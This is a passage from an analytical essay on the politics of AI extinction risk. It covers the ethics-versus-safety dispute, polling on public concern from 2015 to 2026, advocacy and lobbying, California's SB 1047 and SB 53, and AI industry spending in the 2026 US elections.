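When the heads of leading AI companies signed the extinction statement two months later, critics accused the industry of changing the subject. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in the Popular Science article *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. The accusation fits the statement better than the pause letter, because the statement required nothing of the companies, while a pause would have stopped their most important work.

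The safety community probably could not have avoided this criticism by speaking up sooner. The critics objected to its philosophy, donors and priorities, all of which they could have attacked in 2018. The critics' head start probably had more effect on how officials understood AI than on this criticism. If Boine and Rolnick are right, COMPAS helped shape the idea of AI behind the European Commission's draft law.

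### Testing the distraction claim

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction from AI makes people care less about its present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments from 2024, which had 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

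Participants in one group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in style. All participants then rated several possible outcomes.

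The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The next table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of *immediate* harms, compared with the control group. The values in the last column are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses, and researchers usually treat those below 0.05 as significant.

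| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
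| Impact if they happened | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the fall in perceived impact in the second study supports the distraction claim. That fall narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. In the third study, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

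Critics were often worried about the limits on ministers' time and newspaper space. The finding that readers can hold two worries at once is good evidence about how they react to headlines, but it doesn't show that a summit on extinction leaves time for a bill on hiring software.

In *Attention on existential risk from AI*, Grunewald (2023) examined changes in attention and resources for AI ethics after the open letters of that spring. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, interprets the results as a substantial net increase, but warns that much else, including ChatGPT, was changing at the same time. The attention may therefore have grown in spite of the extinction warnings.

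### AlgorithmWatch's objection

Writing for the European research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that they take long-term risks seriously, but they reject longtermists' reasoning. They argue that if you multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people, no present injustice can ever outweigh the result. The 1% is also a personal judgement, because nobody can observe how often superintelligence destroys a civilization. They conclude that the two perspectives are "structurally at odds" as long as one is designed to override the other.

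The argument works against longtermism, but people can fear extinction without being longtermists. About eight billion people are alive now, so a 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths even without counting future generations, though this calculation doesn't answer the objection to the 1% figure. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who sympathizes mainly with the safety side, now recommends dropping longtermist arguments in public and saying plainly that people alive today might die.

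Loi and colleagues also object to the safety community's money and access. They cite the $336 million that Open Philanthropy has directed to safety research and a fellow it placed in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators chosen to lead the Senate's work on AI policy. A defender of quiet engagement would call that placement a success, but AlgorithmWatch sees it as evidence of undue influence.

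### What safety advocates could build on

By the end of 2022, fairness advocates had shown that American lawmakers would ban one use of AI and require audits of another, while some people in the safety community still couldn't name a policy worth proposing.

Safety advocates benefited most from this work in Brussels. Concerns about discrimination and basic rights had shaped the AI Act, so FLI could amend a bill that others had put on the agenda. AlgorithmWatch also wanted rules for general-purpose models, because they could produce discriminatory results, violate privacy and rely on exploited workers. FLI's 2022 paper used similar examples. In Washington, President Biden's 2023 executive order included both civil rights instructions and reporting requirements.

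They inherited less elsewhere. Britain built its AI Safety Institute from scratch. For anyone who wants outside audits of advanced models, New York's experience is mainly a warning that an audit requirement achieves little if companies can ignore it and nobody checks.

### Whether an alliance was possible

In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson joked that the AI ethics and AI safety communities despised each other like the rival Judean liberation fronts in a Monty Python film. Häggström found that demands for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics side, while safety researchers mostly resented being told to stop. He had expected such demands from both sides. Money may partly explain the difference, since people with large grants have less reason to complain about being crowded out.

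Several people proposed cooperation before 2023. In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote about bridging near-term and long-term concerns. In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the blogger Scott Alexander urged people who wanted less racist AI and people who feared being killed by it to join forces, because the companies couldn't control their systems well enough to satisfy either group. FHI had also talked about repairing the split, without result.

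Häggström considers AI ethics and AI safety advocates natural allies against accelerationists, who want AI companies to race ahead with few rules. Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism, instead groups safety advocates with the accelerationists. In Torres's view, the two groups have common roots, and safety advocates will join the race to superintelligence once they think it is safe. Häggström finds this mostly unfair, but he admits that the heads of leading AI companies sign warnings while racing. He too describes the old taboo on slowing down.

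That taboo would have been hard to give up. Fairness advocates wanted to restrain companies that employed many of the safety community's friends, and in 2016 MIRI was advising the White House against broad regulation. Safety groups would also have had to spend money and staff time on the use of AI in policing and hiring, and accept that these issues mattered in their own right. In return, fairness advocates would have had to stop dismissing extinction as science fiction, or at least tolerate partners who talked about it. They had little reason to do so in 2019, when they were winning without help and their reputation rested on harms they could document.

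A general alliance was therefore unlikely, but cooperation on a particular bill was more realistic. Both sides could have supported compulsory incident reports, or outside audits with proper enforcement, without agreeing about superintelligence. The pause letter cited Stochastic Parrots, and even the critics who wrote that paper agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Showing them a draft would have taken FLI almost no effort. They probably still wouldn't have signed, but FLI would have learned which passages they could support before it cited their work.

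## How the public and lawmakers responded after ChatGPT

In 2023 most Americans told pollsters they worried that AI might threaten humanity, and ministers were keen to meet people who could explain why. Critics of the AI safety community's restraint often treat this as proof that the public and ministers would have listened several years earlier. Americans' answers to similar poll questions in 2015 and 2018 suggest that ChatGPT changed how much attention people paid to AI far more than it changed their opinion of it.

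### Two surveys from before ChatGPT

Monmouth University polled 1,005 American adults by phone in spring 2015, a few months after Hawking's warning on the BBC. It found that 44% were worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race (16% very worried and 28% somewhat worried), although only 12% had heard a lot about recent developments in AI and 30% had never heard the term. Just 11% thought AI would do more good than harm, while 42% expected more harm than good.

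The worry was most common among people who had not gone beyond high school, 54% of whom shared it, compared with 28% of college graduates. Officials and their expert advisers were nearly all graduates, so they may have underestimated how many voters were worried.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran a more detailed survey from within the community, questioning 2,000 American adults in June 2018 for FHI's governance programme. They published the results as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019). Asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person, 34% of respondents expected them to harm humanity in the long run, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", possibly meaning extinction. About a quarter expected a good result. Of all respondents, 31% were in favour of building such machines, 27% were against,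 and the rest were neutral or didn't know.

The median respondent gave a 54% chance that such machines would exist by 2028. In an earlier survey that used a somewhat stricter definition, AI researchers gave a 50% chance by 2061. So the public of 2018 didn't find the idea absurd, and if anything took it more seriously than the White House or the House of Lords did.

But people didn't treat the danger as urgent. Zhang and Dafoe also asked them to rate 15 global risks over the next ten years. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* shows that they rated AI among the less likely and less damaging risks, well behind cyberattacks and extreme weather. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that the average American might not have considered AI a serious global risk, or might have expected serious harm only after those ten years.

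Many respondents may have been guessing. Their average answers, taken literally, implied that about eight of the 15 disasters would happen within a decade, each affecting at least a tenth of the world's population. People who answer this way may well change their minds once an opponent gives them a reason to.

### What had changed by early 2023

Two research teams repeated earlier survey questions within three months of ChatGPT's release. Monmouth University (2023) polled 805 adults in late January. Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, in *Preliminary Survey Results*, asked 4,000 Americans whether AI "requires careful management", a question Zhang and Dafoe had used in 2018.

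| American adults | Before ChatGPT | January–February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard a lot about recent AI developments | 12% (2015) | 35% |
| Worried that AI could threaten human existence | 44% (2015) | 55% |
| Expected AI to do more harm than good | 42% (2015) | 41% |
| Agreed that AI needs careful management | 83% (2018) | 91% |
| Totally agreed | 52% (2018) | 71% |

Between 2015 and 2023, the share of people who had heard a lot about AI almost tripled, while the share worried that AI could threaten human existence rose by only a quarter. That 11-point rise is probably real, because sampling error in the two polls would rarely produce a gap of more than about 6.5 points. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good hardly changed, and it had been almost as high in 1987, when another pollster found 39%.

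Monmouth didn't measure worry about AI between 2015 and 2023, so some of the rise may have come before ChatGPT, though ChatGPT is the obvious explanation. People who had heard a lot about AI were also about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing, which would be surprising if news about ChatGPT was causing the worry. The pause letter and the extinction statement can't have caused the rise, since both came out after the interviews.

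The "careful management" question is a weak test of support for regulation, since hardly anyone favours careless management. Dreksler and colleagues concede that the wording invites people to agree. The jump in total agreement is more informative because the wording did not change.

Monmouth University also asked in 2023 whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55% said yes and 41% no. The agency had the support of 70% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans. Support was highest among adults under 35, at 76%, although they were the least worried about AI threatening human existence, at 46%. Support for regulation evidently doesn't always rise with fear of extinction.

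### Wide agreement, little urgency

In 2023, 46% of the 20,810 Americans YouGov polled were concerned that AI might end the human race, although at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. By the end of 2024 the figure had fallen to 36%, according to a much smaller YouGov poll reported by MarketingProfs. It rose again during 2025 (YouGov, 2025). AI systems kept improving throughout, so public concern evidently doesn't follow the technology very closely.

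By September 2026 concern was much higher. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, though people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm one another. It also found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In a May 2023 Quinnipiac poll, 54% thought AI would threaten humanity and 31% thought it would help, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*. The two polls asked different questions, so the wording may explain part of the difference.

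The month was also unusual because a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Coxon accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams, supported him publicly and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%.

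Americans also say they would accept slower progress. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. Keeping the rules was favored by 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. But 79% of respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and Gallup didn't ask which rules respondents had in mind. Most people wanted AI development slowed but not stopped, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

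None of these answers shows that people care much about the subject. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026. In it, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters listed AI among their top two issues. The 25% who expected extinction but didn't list AI were about nine in ten of those who expected it, and they all cared more about at least two other issues. A politician who ignored AI that spring risked very few votes. The share of voters who prioritize AI may have grown since September, but if it was this low three and a half years after ChatGPT, it was surely no higher in 2018.

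In 2018, an advocate could have presented the danger of AI ending humanity to liberals or conservatives without much risk of sounding like the other side. That advantage seems to have disappeared. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. However, the split over a federal agency in January 2023 suggests that Republicans would have disliked some remedies from the start.

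### Which warnings move people

Campaigners might have raised the salience of AI themselves, so it matters which messages work. Extinction does badly in most experiments on the subject.

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans four randomly chosen messages at a time and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each person did this 15 times. Messages about jobs and children scored best. Messages about existential risk scored worst overall and ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

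Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a disaster unlike anything they have experienced. Their test doesn't show which of these explanations is right, if any. It also measures only relative appeal, because somebody unmoved by all 18 messages has to pick a favourite, and the worst message might still persuade a useful minority. In focus groups, people who cared a great deal about their jobs rarely thought of politics as the answer and often felt they should just retrain.

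A British trial by the Social Change Lab in March 2026 came closer to measuring action. It randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation.

Only one of these experiments predates ChatGPT. In their 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe showed some people a message about AI's threat to humanity before asking whether the United States should invest more in military AI and cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. The message made no detectable difference to either answer. A description of the dangers of an arms race did slightly reduce support for military investment. Both questions were about foreign policy, so people might have responded differently to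 one about regulating companies.

Extinction warnings can still change beliefs. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated AI more capable of causing such a disaster after reading a few headlines about it, and the reaction to Coxon's post shows that the subject can attract enormous attention when an insider raises it. But a mass campaign in 2018 would have had no such insider and no chatbot to point to, and extinction was probably the worst theme for it. The best themes would also have been hard to use, because hardly anyone had yet lost a job to a language model or seen a child become attached to one.

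Campaigning on a harm that worries more people has drawbacks too. ControlAI now talks openly about human extinction, but it once campaigned against deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people). One critic later accused it of exaggerating that problem to slow AI down. ControlAI's Gabriel Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading.

### ControlAI's 112 supporters

Persuading lawmakers is different from persuading the public because advocates can meet each lawmaker and need to convince far fewer people. By February 2026, ControlAI reported that it had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in a little over a year and that 112 supported its campaign. If all 112 were briefed before they gave their support, up to three-quarters of the briefed lawmakers supported the campaign, though lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than the rest.

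The statement they backed mentions the risk of extinction and warns that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security". It asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. Experts had told Alfour that politicians would not listen to any of this and advised him to talk about current issues.

One reader of Alfour's account was unimpressed, counting only 35 of the 112 lawmakers in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. The others sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The reader looked up five of the 35 at random and found that one had spoken about superintelligence. For the other four, the reader found either nothing or comments on topics such as deepfakes and the climate effects of data centres.

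The reader also found a motion from 3 February 2026, signed by 33 members of the Commons, that called for restrictions on chatbots to protect people's mental health, especially children's. The reader inferred from the similar numbers that a fair number of members dislike AI and that it isn't difficult to get about 35 of them to sign something.

Alfour answered that he had meant to show that the experts had been wrong about what politicians were willing to hear, not to offer an impact report. He added that the reader had overlooked the briefings and two debates in the House of Lords that January. The reader acknowledged the debates but noted that the Lords have little power and discuss several subjects every working day.

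The evidence supports Alfour's narrower claim. The campaign on superintelligence attracted about as many members of the Commons as the motion on protecting children from chatbots, even though superintelligence was supposed to frighten politicians away and protecting children is usually one of the easiest causes in politics. However, ControlAI had worked on its campaign for a year, while the chatbot motion probably needed only weeks.

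Signing also carried little political risk for Labour members, because the governing party had already promised binding rules in its manifesto and they could sign without opposing their own leaders. Another reader distinguished symbolic acts like this from laws that would cost companies a lot of money, and thought advocates could win such laws only by changing how lawmakers see the world. Alfour replied that he wants a series of public commitments, each harder than the last. Members of the Commons had taken an early step by February 2026, but the promised bill had not appeared.

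American lawmakers have started to call for stricter measures. Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence and arranged a briefing for other senators on its dangers. One senator's proposal does not show that a majority would support a ban.

### The House of Lords in 2018 and 2026

The House of Lords AI committee set superintelligence aside in 2018, but in a debate on 8 January 2026 several peers called it one of the most serious problems facing the country. According to Hansard, Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened the debate by thanking ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. He asked the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and to seek an international agreement prohibiting it. Lord Goldsmith, another Conservative, also wanted a prohibition until people know how to control such systems, and asked whether data centres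 should have emergency shutdown mechanisms. Fairfax estimated that there were five years to act, which Baroness Cass thought might be too generous.

Other speakers had different concerns. Baroness Kidron worried mainly about Britain's dependence on American technology companies. Lord Colgrain complained that the government's delay in regulating was leaving businesses uncertain. Baroness Bennett, a Green, thought there was a lot of hype about human-level AI and talked mostly about power cuts and other threats to infrastructure.

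The 2018 committee spent months taking evidence and published an agreed report, whereas the 2026 speeches came from a few peers who chose to attend a short debate on a question one of them had tabled, so they don't represent the House as a whole. Lord Fairfax said he had worried about the subject since reading a book about it in his youth, and had first raised it in the Lords in his twenties. ControlAI therefore helped a man who already agreed with it to make his case, which is useful work but poor evidence of persuasion.

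### Why 2023 says little about 2018

Lawmakers in 2023 had seen a machine write essays and answer questions, which nobody could have shown them in 2018. Their interest would be strong evidence that they had been willing to listen in 2018 only if it had been unlikely without that willingness. Suppose lawmakers in 2018 were equally likely to be receptive or unreceptive. If receptive lawmakers had a 90% chance of responding well after ChatGPT, and unreceptive ones a 70% chance, then a good response raises the probability that they were receptive in 2018 from 50% to only about 56%.

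ControlAI's success is even weaker evidence of what advocates could have achieved earlier. Alfour says he shows lawmakers the 2023 extinction statement more often than any other evidence, and Fairfax and Goldsmith both quoted it in the Lords. An advocate in 2018 had the milder 2015 letter and the Asilomar principles, neither of which contained such a blunt warning from the people building the technology. The community could perhaps have organized a blunter statement sooner, but the heads of the leading AI companies might not have signed it before they had a product that impressed so many people.

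The polls from 2015 and 2018 are better evidence because people answered them without having seen ChatGPT. They are evidence against the claim that the public would have dismissed the idea, and they suggest that a modest safeguard, such as a duty to report dangerous incidents, would have been fairly popular in principle. But they provide no evidence that voters would have rewarded a legislator for proposing one, and they can't show how well support would have held up against a well-funded opposing campaign.

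The polls also leave out the legislators who would have had to write the law. Legislators can act without public pressure if experts and colleagues support the idea, but most of the experts advising governments in those years thought superintelligence was too distant to regulate. Their advice is a better guide than public polling to what lawmakers would have done in 2018.

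## Whether the 2023 surge in advocacy provoked organized opposition

Companies and investors began organizing against AI regulation in the United States in 2023, the same year safety advocates began campaigning publicly. Some people conclude that the advocates provoked this opposition, a process political scientists call counter-mobilization. Leicht's complaint that safety laws gained opponents faster than supporters fits this view. Others think companies with so much money at stake would have hired lobbyists whatever the advocates did. The answer affects how much an earlier campaign could have gained. Advocates in 2018 might have met little resistance, or they might only have brought the lobbyists in five years sooner.

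### Lobbyists in Washington

OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in American politics, counts the organizations that report lobbying the federal government on AI. The count rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023, according to Henshall's *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (2024), and later articles put the 2023 figure at 458 or 460. Tech Edition's *AI companies increased federal lobbying in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) gives 648 for 2024, an increase of 41% that the article misprints as 141%. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* gives only 462 for 2024, but it came out before that November's election, when the year's count was still incomplete.

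The consumer group Public Citizen counts individual lobbyists. Its report *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) also included searches for data centres and self-driving vehicles, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those from OpenSecrets.

| Year | Organizations lobbying on AI (OpenSecrets) | Lobbyists working on AI (Public Citizen) | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
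| 2020 | | 1,311 | 11% |
| 2021 | | 1,269 | 10% |
| 2022 | 158 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 458 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 648 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | | 3,570 | 26% |

Many of these lobbyists were not opposing safety rules. Some worked for universities, unions and advocacy groups, and most of the corporate clients don't build AI models. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists in 2025, with 91, but hospitals, retailers and film companies had them too. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (2024), an earlier count, found that only 16% of clients came from the technology industry. Some of the growth is also relabelling. In Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts*, the head of one industry group said that anyone who used to lobby on technology has "probably rebranded" as an AI lobbyist.

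Still, according to ABC News, most of the industry's lobbyists mainly wanted to convince Washington that fears about AI were overblown and that the United States didn't need a law like Europe's. They worked by explaining the technology. "On AI, we are pushing on an open door," said the chief lobbyist of a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. Safety advocates had benefited from the same openness in 2023. A lobbyist from the Center for AI Safety's political arm told the reporter that this kind of teaching was "incredibly powerful", but the companies could send many more people to do it.

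### Politico's reports on Open Philanthropy

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarizing the article for Fortune, described a group with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic that was "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy funded, had placed many of the fellows. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest, saying the AI industry was putting its own people into Congress to write laws about AI. Horizon answered that it didn't pursue particular policies or screen fellows for their opinions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured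 influence*.

Stretton treated Open Philanthropy, a charity worried about AI, as an arm of the AI industry. The charity had made this easy, because its funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, owned part of Anthropic. He gave the stake to his charity only in 2025, when it was reportedly worth about $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

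That December, Politico reported that RAND, under Jason Matheny, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, including its reporting requirements. Republicans took up the story. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, sent a letter demanding the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million, that Matheny sat on Horizon's board and on the trust that oversees Anthropic, and that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress.

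Most of the letter, however, is about censorship. Cruz accused the Biden administration of wanting to control what AI systems could say, as he thought it had done with social media, and called the government's safety standards "woke". The letter hardly mentions extinction, and Cruz had little interest in whether superintelligence was dangerous. He used the safety community's connections as evidence in an older dispute over censorship.

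Politico and Cruz were attacking quiet engagement. The pause letter was public from the start, but the fellowships and the drafting looked suspicious partly because few people had known about them. Public restraint therefore didn't protect the community from a backlash, and it gave opponents something to uncover. Readers in the community found the coverage unfair. One complained in the forum discussion *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* that the same Politico reporter treated industry lobbying as business as usual and philanthropy as "weird and possibly nefarious".

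By then safety advocates were setting up more groups in Washington. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* described two of them in autumn 2023. The founder of one was paying for it himself, and Open Philanthropy was indirectly funding the other.

### Accelerationists, IBM and Meta

The accelerationist movement began slightly before the surge in advocacy. In mid-2022 a few pseudonymous writers on Twitter began promoting "effective accelerationism", a name that parodies effective altruism. They thought the real danger was attempts to slow technology. Effective altruists' ideas were around well before the pause letter, so the accelerationists were reacting to those ideas more than to any campaign.

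The movement's most important sympathizer was Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* appeared on 16 October 2023, three days after Politico's first article. Andreessen argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths and that these deaths would be a form of murder. His list of ideas that he says are used to demoralize society begins with "existential risk" but also includes sustainability, technology ethics and corporate social responsibility. He was evidently angry at the safety community, but he would have had many other opponents without it.

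By mid-2024 lobbyists were promoting these opinions. Politico, quoted in the same forum discussion, described a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta that also involved Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that strict rules would hand America's lead to China. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, had talked with IBM and its allies for months. He now called licences for advanced AI "the wrong path" and thought his colleagues had become more realistic.

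IBM and Meta had commercial reasons to fight licensing. They released models that anyone could download and modify, and a licence requirement might have made that impossible. Like the safety community, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed licences. He recommended them at a Senate hearing in May 2023, where IBM's representative argued for regulating particular uses of AI instead. So the campaign was partly a quarrel between companies, and IBM would have had the same reason to lobby if Altman had been the only person proposing licences.

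Some lawmakers probably became less enthusiastic about the subject for reasons other than lobbying. Ted Lieu, the Democratic co-chair, said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked" him out. A year later he told Politico that being scared wasn't enough to legislate and that he would need to know "what is the threat or the harm". An advocate with a detailed proposal might have been able to answer that question.

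### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the first serious American attempt to regulate catastrophic risk from AI by law. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. California's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

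Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's SB 1047, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Opponents said it would drive start-ups out of California and make it too risky to release open models, though the bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and hardly any start-up could have spent that much. Anthropic won amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out large models whether or not anyone used them for something dangerous.

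Altman had signed the extinction statement and asked Congress for a licensing agency, yet his company opposed a bill that was less strict than licensing. Companies can easily support regulation in general and still oppose any rule that might get them sued.

A year later to the day, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it leaves out the parts of SB 1047 that frightened companies most. The industry fought it much less fiercely. Both bills came from the same legislator and dealt with the same danger, and the safety community supported both, so the difference in cost is the likeliest reason for the milder opposition. (It isn't a clean comparison, because Newsom had commissioned an expert report in between, which gave the second bill some cover.)

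### Attempts to override the states

State bills gave companies a reason to want a federal law that would override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz promoted a version of this provision, which the Senate removed from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order intended to discourage states from regulating AI, mainly by suing them and threatening to withhold federal funding.

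Overriding state rules was one of the main subjects of AI lobbying that year, and income from AI lobbying reached a record in the last quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *The AI Industry Boom* (2026). The industry benefited from the new administration in other ways. Trump cancelled Biden's order on his first day back in office, and his July AI plan repeated many of the industry's talking points, according to the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute. Bloomberg Government notes that he also approved sales of advanced chips to China, which undid part of the 2022 export controls.

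The ten-year ban would have covered far more than catastrophic risk. It would have taken away many state rules on hiring software and automated decisions, which fairness advocates had won with little help from the safety community. A company that wanted only to punish people who talked about extinction would not have needed such a broad ban.

### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025, a few weeks after the Senate vote, with about $100 million. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network supports light regulation and one national set of rules. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election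 bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

A rival network, Public First, followed within months to counter it. Public First supports stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. However, Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit it funded from spending the money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million.

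Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state safety law for developers of advanced AI, and was running for Congress in Manhattan. According to Sledge, the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores. That was 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. Stan's figures add up to slightly more, with more than $8.1 million spent against Bores and about $15 million in support.

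Bores's loss in the June Democratic primary was an odd victory for the industry. His allies had spent nearly twice as much as the opposing network, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and wanted regulation. Other legislators may still have learned that writing a safety bill can draw millions of dollars in attack ads.

### The November 2026 elections

Published totals for AI money in the elections range from about $10 million to $250 million, because they measure different things.

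| Amount | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| About $250 million | Spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together | White |
| Over $180 million | Donations by AI companies and their leaders, including Anthropic's, to super PACs and groups that hide their donors | Campaign Legal Center |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs only, on both sides, across 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
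| $50.7 million | Spending by the two main AI networks in primaries | Sledge |
| About $10 million | Leading the Future's spending in the general election | Stan |

The first and third figures are consistent because crypto accounts for $170 million of the total in White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). The donations in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) exceed the AI spending partly because groups don't spend everything they receive on elections. Leading the Future, for example, finished with just over $20 million unspent.

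White found that in competitive races most of the crypto and AI money went to candidates who lost. The close general election on which Leading the Future spent the most was the South Carolina Senate race, where it put $4.8 million behind Darline Graham, a Republican. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The network mostly backed candidates in safe seats, so their wins are weak evidence that the spending worked. A few days before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

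But these were Democratic landslides, and AI probably didn't cause them. Most Republicans in close races lost whether Leading the Future or Public First had supported them. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) said that this was not "the AI election", but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more voters cited corruption or the cost of living.

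Voters gave their clearest verdict on AI in local ballots, rejecting data centres in 40 of 41 measures. They complained mostly about electricity, water and noise. Safety advocates had done little to create this anger, which hurt the industry more than the advocates' spending did.

### Why the industry organized

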